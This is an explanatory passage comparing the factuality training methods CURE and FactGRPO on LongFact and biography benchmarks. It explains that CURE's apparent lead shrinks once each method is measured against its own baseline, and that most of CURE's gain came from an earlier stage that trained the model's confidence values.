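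CURE's published accuracy is higher than FactGRPO's, but the lead disappears when each method is compared with its own baseline. CURE scored 90.2% against FactGRPO's 79.4% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, and 65.9% against 47.1% on biographies. Liu and Wang took the FactGRPO figures from the FactGRPO paper, where the same untrained Llama model scored much lower than it did in their own evaluation.

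| Test | CURE | FactGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 74.5% → 90.2% | 60.0% → 79.4% |
| Biographies | 45.7% → 65.9% | 25.9% → 47.1% |

CURE gained 15.7 and 20.2 points, and FactGRPO gained 19.4 and 21.2. The baselines differ so much that even this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that CURE's reward works better. VeriScore measured the accuracy of both methods and also supplied correctness labels for training them.

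Most of CURE's improvement came before training with the penalty per claim. An earlier stage taught the model to give more accurate confidence values, and raised accuracy on biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%. The program deletes claims with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer. Training with the penalty per claim then added 1.2 points on biographies, 0.4 on LongFact and 1.9 on FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead to hallucinations.
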